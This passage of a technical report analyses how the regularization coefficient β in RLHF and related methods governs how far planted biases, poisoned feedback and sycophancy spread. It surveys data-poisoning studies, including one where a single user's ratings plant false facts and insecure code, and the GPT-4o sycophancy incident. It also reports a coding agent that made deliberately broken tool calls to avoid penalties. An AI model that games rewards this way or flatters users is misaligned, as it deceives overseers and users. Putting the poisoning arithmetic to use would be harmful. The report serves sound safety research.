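They are still far smaller than they would be at the optimum of the objective. If the new reward models favoured the keyword by 0.61, as the first one did, full training would have produced the Qwen result with β ≈ 0.7 and the Llama result with β ≈ 1.7. This calculation treats each starting model as the honest policy. The nominal β was 0.001, hundreds of times lower. The reported rates come from the checkpoint with the highest win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1. This selection is a form of early stopping, and here it seems to have restrained the policy much more than the KL penalty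 did.

The next table supports the same conclusion with results for four reward models that the team used to train the original biased model with PPO. InfoRM is designed to discard information unrelated to preferences, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds artificial comparisons to break up accidental correlations.

| Reward model | Extra reward for the keyword | Keyword version ranked higher | Highest keyword rate under PPO |
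|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 77% | 100% |
| WARM | 0.64 | 97% | 100% |
| InfoRM | 0.60 | 87% | 59% |
| RRM | 0.27 | 63% | 67% |

With β = 0.001, even the smallest of these shifts would multiply the odds by exp(270), so the size of the shift can't explain the differences in the last column. InfoRM gave the keyword nearly the same bonus as the standard model, but the keyword rate stopped at 59%. The policies that used the keyword less also improved less, with win rates of 0.64 for InfoRM and 0.70 for RRM, compared with over 0.9 for WARM. Those policies may have changed less in every respect.

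### Repeated rounds and diluted data

Hahm and colleagues also trained for five rounds. After each round they collected comparisons of the best model's answers, refitted the reward model to the old and new comparisons, and restarted PPO from the initial model. The keyword spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth, but answer quality also improved more slowly in those two rounds.

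By the fifth round, both answers contained the keyword in 65% of comparisons, up from 3%. These comparisons give no information about whether the keyword is good. The share of all comparisons in which only the winner had the keyword fell from 41% to 17%. A reward model seems to learn a feature less strongly when fewer comparisons pair an answer that has it with one that doesn't, even if those comparisons favour the feature just as heavily. The isolated-pair formula doesn't predict this effect, because the comparisons in which only one answer had the keyword still favoured it by about 400 to 1.

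*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, first posted in July 2025) supports the opposite conclusion. It tested whether one user, with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, could change what a model tells everyone else. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from ratings of single answers. The regularization coefficient was 0.1, and the malicious user supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings.

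One target was a claim that a made-up animal existed. In multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the form of the attack. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. KTO doesn't optimize exactly the objective in this report, but the log-odds rule gives a rough estimate of the reward shifts these changes correspond to, 0.30 and 0.36 at β = 0.1. On an isolated pair, false reports could produce these shifts by turning an even vote into 57–43 or 59–41.

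For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. In this experiment the team also varied the amount of ordinary feedback and found that the absolute number of malicious ratings mattered most. A hundred malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a rate of 73%. This is consistent with the rule that only the share of false votes counts, because the ordinary ratings concerned other subjects and the malicious user cast nearly all the votes on the relevant prompts.

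The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, 40% of them malicious, the model returned to its earlier answers about the made-up animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, 16% of its answers were false. Insecure code was the exception, as the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions with only 200 malicious ratings.

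The log-odds rule offers one explanation. A model choosing between two printed options gives each a substantial probability, so a moderate shift can change its choice. In free text, the false claim starts out extremely rare, and the same shift leaves it rare. The insecure pattern is common in real code, so the model would already have written it occasionally. Hillel and colleagues similarly say that strengthening an existing habit is easier than adding a new fact. But they didn't measure the starting probabilities in a way that would settle whether this explanation is right, and poor generalization from the malicious ratings to new prompts could produce the same results.

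They repeated the experiment on the made-up animal with DPO and reported an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in free text. They call this comparable to KTO, though it is far below 65%. Evidently, the same amount of false feedback can move the policy much more under one method than another, even when both use the same nominal coefficient.

### Keyword rates as n grows

Best-of-n is easier to test against theory than training is, because it involves no optimization that might stop early. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned a version of their biased model that linked quality with the keyword on prompts both with and without "can you". They then applied best-of-n to its answers.

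The ceiling in the table is the chance that at least one of the n draws contains the keyword, 1 − (1 − p)^n, with p = 45.4%. The last column assumes that the rewards of answers with and without the keyword follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Fitting the n = 2 result puts their means 1.8 standard deviations apart, and the column's entries for larger n are predictions from that fit.

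| n | Observed keyword rate | Ceiling | Two normal distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% | 65.0% (fitted) |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% | 81.7% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% | 91.8% |
| 16 | 97.2% | 99.99% | 96.4% |

The observed rates stay below the ceiling and match the predictions to within two points. Each rate comes from 500 prompts, so sampling error alone is about one or two points. The result for n = 2 implies that an answer with the keyword beats one without it about 90% of the time. At that rate, selecting the best of sixteen answers removes nearly all those without the keyword, even though two random answers would often have given a user a choice between one with it and one without.

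In the main experiment, where the correlation was strongest on prompts containing "can you", the rate rose from 20% with one draw to 60% with sixteen. The ceiling would be 97% if the base rate were 20% on every prompt, but the base rate varied between prompts. About a fifth of the prompts contain the phrase. If the base rate is 42% on those and 12% on the rest, the ceiling falls to 89%, and it falls further if the 12% comes mostly from a few prompts where "AI" is a natural word to use.

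That unevenness probably explains most of the gap between 60% and 89%. The average reward was 6.6 for answers with the keyword and −1.9 for those without it. Given the overall spread of 3.9, the spread within each group must have been about 2, so an answer with the keyword would have scored higher than nearly any answer without it. On many prompts, probably none of the sixteen answers contained the keyword.

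By the same arithmetic, the bias also affected prompts without the phrase. Even if best-of-16 returned the keyword on every prompt with the phrase, it must have returned it on about half of the others to reach 60% overall, compared with 12% of them without selection.

Similar increases appeared for nine other planted biases, including promotion of Coca-Cola, praise of military strength and statements about the model's own survival. They also appeared on three other prompt sets and with a biased model built from Llama 3.1 8B.

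### When the bias is unrelated to quality

The covariance identity implies that selection can't amplify a behaviour unrelated to the reward weight. Hahm and colleagues tested something close to this by building models in which the keyword was less strongly linked to quality. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, the keyword rate rose from 11.0% with one draw to 33.2% with sixteen. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, it didn't rise. In that model's comparisons, the keyword appeared in only the winning answer 5.7% of the time and in only the losing answer 9.2% of the time, so the reward model wasn't trained to favour it.

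They also replaced their reward model with four public ones, none of them trained on the biased comparisons. On pairs with similar content, all four preferred the answer without the keyword, by margins of at least 70 to 30. The keyword rate still rose with n, because the keyword appeared in the model's good answers but not in its bad ones. The rate depends on the covariance between keyword and reward among the responses the policy writes. A developer who audits a reward model with artificial pairs could therefore find no bias, or even the opposite bias, and still see the behaviour spread.

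Manipulation therefore explains only part of the rises in the table above. The rises come from both the extra reward for the keyword and the reward for quality, which honest labels would also have produced.

Another experiment mixed biased comparisons into ordinary ones. Once 5% of the comparisons favoured the keyword, the bias spread under best-of-n about as much as with the fully biased dataset. The team tried only 0%, 3% and 5%, so the threshold is known only roughly. But a sharp rise followed by little further change is what theory predicts for a rule that depends only on rank.

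*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, combined best-of-n with training. It added comparisons that favoured positive or negative mentions of a chosen name, such as Pfizer or Coca-Cola, to two public datasets, amounting to 1% of one and about 5% of the other. On the second dataset, the reward model ranked the wanted positive texts above the originally preferred answers 31% of the time before the manipulation and 95% after it. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at 72%, so a developer checking that number would not have noticed the manipulation.

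The team then ran up to three rounds of applying best-of-32 and training the language model on the winners. In most cases, one round at least doubled the frequency of the wanted texts, and further rounds usually raised it more. Best-of-32 can make a rare response up to 32 times as frequent, so doubling is a modest gain. The model may have imitated the winners imperfectly, and its own mentions of the name may have scored lower than the polished examples that the attackers wrote.

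The attack was also less effective when the developer used separate data for the reward model and for the initial fine-tuning of the language model. With shared data, the language model learns to write some of the texts the attacker wants before any selection. Using separate data makes those texts less likely at the start, which lowers the maximum effect selection can have.

### Whether the reward predicts the direction

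Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on a naturally occurring bias. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one, and generated 128 responses to each, half from a model instructed to support the user and half from a model instructed to correct the user. Three public reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. On 30–40% of the prompts, the supportive responses had the higher average reward. This share was similar for all three reward models, so larger models in this range did not reduce the bias.

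The team then divided the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting answers had the higher average reward, and applied best-of-n to a different model's answers. As n increased, the share of answers that agreed with the user's mistake rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction.

This result wasn't guaranteed, even though the selection used the same reward model that had defined the two groups. An average over one model's responses needn't predict which of another model's responses score highest. In theory, a few exceptional responses on the less favoured side can reverse the effect of strong selection. That may have happened on individual prompts, but not often enough to change the direction for either group.

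The size of the effect is less certain than its sign. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may have differed in tone as well as in agreement, and a reward model that gives encouraging language higher scores would look biased towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't control for length or sentiment.

They also report that, across all the prompts, the second model agreed with users' mistakes more often after PPO training than before. This matches the theory less directly than the best-of-n result does. The reward models they tested favoured correction on most prompts, so a rise in the overall rate requires either larger changes on the minority of prompts or a PPO reward with a different bias.

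### Predictions without a test

The experiments support the theory's predictions about the direction of effects where they test them. A behaviour spreads when it is associated with high reward, does not spread when it isn't, and spreads further under a lower β when false labels have reversed the ranking. The experiments also support the theory's numerical predictions for best-of-n, but mostly not for trained policies, because those runs either used a β so small that the formula predicts saturation or stopped long before the optimum.

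These experiments leave some of the more surprising predictions untested. They did not measure whether the gain shrinks at low β when a manipulation leaves the honest ranking in place, whether a few accidental high rewards can make a manipulation backfire, or whether best-of-n is the safer choice when the reward spread is large. None seriously tested the cap of tanh(Δ/4β) or observed how raters change their reports when they know the developer's β.

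The first of these would take fairly little compute to test. It requires an honest reward model, a manipulated one, and a training run with each at several values of β. In the earlier example with an honest gap of 0.5 and a shift of 0.3, the difference between the two runs should peak near β = 0.2 and almost vanish by β = 0.05. A few hundred prompts would be enough to show this, provided they all have about the same honest gap. On an ordinary benchmark, where the gaps vary widely, the peak would average out, and the experiment would seem to confirm that weaker regularization never helps.

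## Observation: regularization strength and feedback incidents in deployed systems

In the experiments above, the researchers chose β themselves. For deployed models, outsiders depend on the developer to publish it, and the published values are mostly for older models or models with downloadable weights.

### Published coefficients

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on rankings by about 40 contractors. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a family of open chat models trained with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Programs that check answers to mathematics or coding problems provide much of the reward in newer recipes, such as DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and the Allen Institute for AI's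 *Olmo 3* (2025). *Euston* (2026), a smaller research project, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to give true-or-false answers.

| Model | Source of the reward | β | Treatment of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Learned preferences | 0.02 | Shifted, not rescaled |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Learned preferences | 0.01 | Whitened |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B | Learned preferences | 0.005 | Whitened |
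| DeepSeek-R1 | Checkable answers, plus learned preferences in the last 400 steps | 0.001 | Standardized within each group |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Checkable answers and a rubric-based reward model | Varies by domain, values not given | Group average subtracted |
| Olmo 3 Think | Checkable answers and chat scored by a language model | No penalty | Group average subtracted |
| Euston | Checkable answers | 0.001 | Standardized within each group |

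InstructGPT's rewards stay on the Bradley–Terry scale, so its β translates directly into votes. At the optimum, raising a response from 50% to 90% takes a reward shift of 0.044, which means moving an even vote to 51.1%. With β = 2, it would take a vote of 98.8%. The InstructGPT team tried that value and got poor results, as it did with no penalty at all. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. So a developer who tunes β for quality may well choose a setting at which small reward shifts have large effects. (The team also mixed in training on ordinary text, which restrains the policy in a way that β doesn't measure.)

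Meta whitened its scores (rescaled them to mean 0 and variance 1), so its β is in standard deviations of the reward. For the two largest models, a reward shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation could raise an event's probability by up to 46 percentage points. But Meta trained for only 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so the policies may have ended well short of the optimum.

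Llama 2's reward could also magnify a shift in the safety score before β had any effect. The reward used a response's safety score if the prompt was a safety prompt or if that score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. Meta then converted the chosen score to log-odds. If a response to an ordinary prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9, and false safety labels lower its safety score from 0.16 to 0.14, the safety score falls by only 0.16 in log-odds. But the reward falls by 4.0 before whitening, because 0.14 replaces 0.9.

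A β value means little on its own. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a research framework that can replace human raters with simulated ones, settled on a β of 0.02 for human preferences and 0.002 for simulated ones, and noted that suitable values depend on the reward scale and on when training stops.

### Weaker penalties for reasoning models

Several developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) explains that the policy moves far from the reference anyway and that keeping a copy of the reference model uses compute. *Olmo 3* calls the omission common practice and reports that it did not cause over-optimization or instability. DeepSeek found that the best strength differs by domain and mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

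When a program checks the answers, there are no human raters who could exploit weak regularization by misreporting, so a manipulator would have to corrupt the answer key or the checking program. But some recipes without a KL penalty also include tasks that no program can check. About a fifth of the prompts used to train Olmo 3 Think were general chat, and another language model, Qwen3 32B, scored the responses from 0 to 1, without a reference answer when the prompt was open-ended. Human raters can't change those scores by misreporting, but any bias in the judge affects training, which has no KL penalty (β = 0).

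The Allen Institute later extended the 32B model's run from 750 steps to 2,300. The model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 72.5 to 78.1, while its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures chat quality, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Either over-optimization against the judge or the training on mathematics and code could explain the fall.

Lambert describes research suggesting that, even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning tends to find a policy close to the starting one in KL divergence when many policies solve a new task. This tendency gives only limited protection against manipulation of the reward model, because the nearest policy that scores well on distorted rewards still reflects the distortion.

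DeepSeek limited the influence of learned preferences mainly by using them briefly. R1's second reinforcement-learning stage used preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because the team found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The earlier DeepSeek-V3 provided the helpfulness labels, judging each pair four times. Over the whole stage, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while AIME 2024 accuracy rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. The team attributes the main gains to instruction-following and user preferences, so a few hundred steps were probably enough to change the model's style considerably.

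DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. According to the supplement to the R1 paper, the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and updating the reference balances exploration against stability. A persistent reward shift accumulates under such a schedule, but if the second stage kept to it, at most one replacement would have fallen within the 400 steps that used preferences.

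*DeepSeek-V3.2* changes two details of GRPO that can matter as much as β. It stops dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, and it corrects the KL estimate so that its gradient matches that of the ordinary KL penalty. These changes restore the usual objective, in which raising a response's reward by Δ adds Δ/β to its log-odds. DeepSeek doesn't give β for general tasks, so outsiders can't calculate the size of this effect.

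### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts within about a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what changed in training.

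The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI reported no manipulation. Neither account gives β, the weight on the new signal, or the share of users who rated responses. The users who liked agreeable answers were presumably sincere, but a new reward term moves the tilted policy in the same way as a manipulation. If the developer adds a term f with weight w to the old reward r₀, the policy becomes

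π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( r₀(y)/β ) exp( w f(y)/β )

The new term therefore shifts each response's reward by w f(y), and the log-odds of A against B change by

w [ f(A) − f(B) ] / β

If the developer keeps the total weight at one, the reward is (1 − w)r₀ + w f, and the change is

w { [ f(A) − f(B) ] − [ r₀(A) − r₀(B) ] } / β

The second bracket is the effect of weakening the old signal. If the old signal was holding A back, that bracket is negative, so subtracting it helps A further.

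Under these formulas, someone who shifts f by Δ shifts the total reward by wΔ, which has the same effect as shifting the whole reward by Δ under a coefficient of β/w. A signal with a weight of 0.1 in a system with β = 0.01 is therefore as exposed to manipulation as the entire reward would be with β = 0.1.

Weak regularization could also explain why changes that seemed harmless separately caused trouble together. Suppose the reference policy gives a flattering and a candid answer equal probability, the primary signal scores the flattering answer 0.3 lower, and two changes each raise the flattering answer's reward by 0.2. With β = 0.05, the flattering answer's probability is 0.2% at first, 12% after either change alone, and 88% after both. With β = 1, the figures are 43%, 48% and 52%. The two changes together reverse the ranking at either β, but the policy strongly favors the flattering answer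 only when β is small. OpenAI hasn't published the numbers needed to test this possible explanation.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and no deployment evaluation measured it. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

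The A/B test was weak evidence because its metrics included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, the same kind of feedback the new reward term encouraged. A model trained to earn more approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better. A manipulation confined to a few topics would be even harder to detect, because the metrics average over all conversations.

By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The rollback removed every part of the update at once, so nobody could tell from it how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, treat behaviour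 problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

### Coding assistants that learn from their users

A major ChatGPT update came every few months, but the code editor Cursor updates some of its models several times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Releasing a new checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

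In Cursor's simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is p − 0.25, so the best policy shows it only when p exceeds 25%. If honest users would accept a certain suggestion 24% of the time, but 2% of the users who see it always accept it to promote it, the acceptance rate rises to 25.5%. Without a KL penalty, the best policy then switches from never showing the suggestion to always showing it. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that shows the suggestion half the time, the probability of showing it would rise only from 47.5% to 51.3%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and the company gives no β.

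*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model, runs evaluations to catch regressions and can release a new checkpoint about every five hours. In an A/B test, edits were 2.28% more likely to persist in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

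The team describes two ways the model exploited flaws in the reward during training. At first, the team discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. A broken call let the model avoid a negative reward on tasks it was likely to fail, so it learned to make such calls deliberately. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the other case, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team saw the rate of edits falling in its monitoring and changed the reward.

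Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when the model fails them. This is persuasive for broken tool calls but less so for false feedback, since the people affected may be too few to change an aggregate metric and the feedback itself would indicate success. Neither post discusses users who manipulate the signal. Large batches dilute any one person's influence on common tasks, but a user might supply most of the feedback about an obscure software library. This matters because ordinary ratings on other subjects did little to weaken a concentrated attack in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments.

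### What outsiders can't calculate

An observer who sees only a model's outputs can infer at most the ratio of a reward shift to β. If flattering answers rise from 10% to 30% of responses, their log-odds have risen by 1.35. A reward shift of 0.0135 with β = 0.01 would produce that change, and so would a shift of 0.135 with β = 0.1. For an isolated pair of responses with an even vote, the first shift requires moving the vote to 50.3% and the second requires moving it to 53.4%. An observer who doesn't know β therefore can't tell how much false feedback the change would have taken, or whether sincere feedback caused it.

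Even when β is published, much of this remains unknown. InstructGPT had its labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, so one of the 40 labelers could supply up to 36 comparisons on a single prompt.

The InstructGPT team measured how well its reward models carried over to new raters. It divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the excluded group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training groups. This suggests that no group had very unusual preferences overall, but a rater who lied only about tram lines would hardly affect such an average. Measuring the gain from manipulation would require a comparison with a policy trained on honest reports, and none of these developers has published one.
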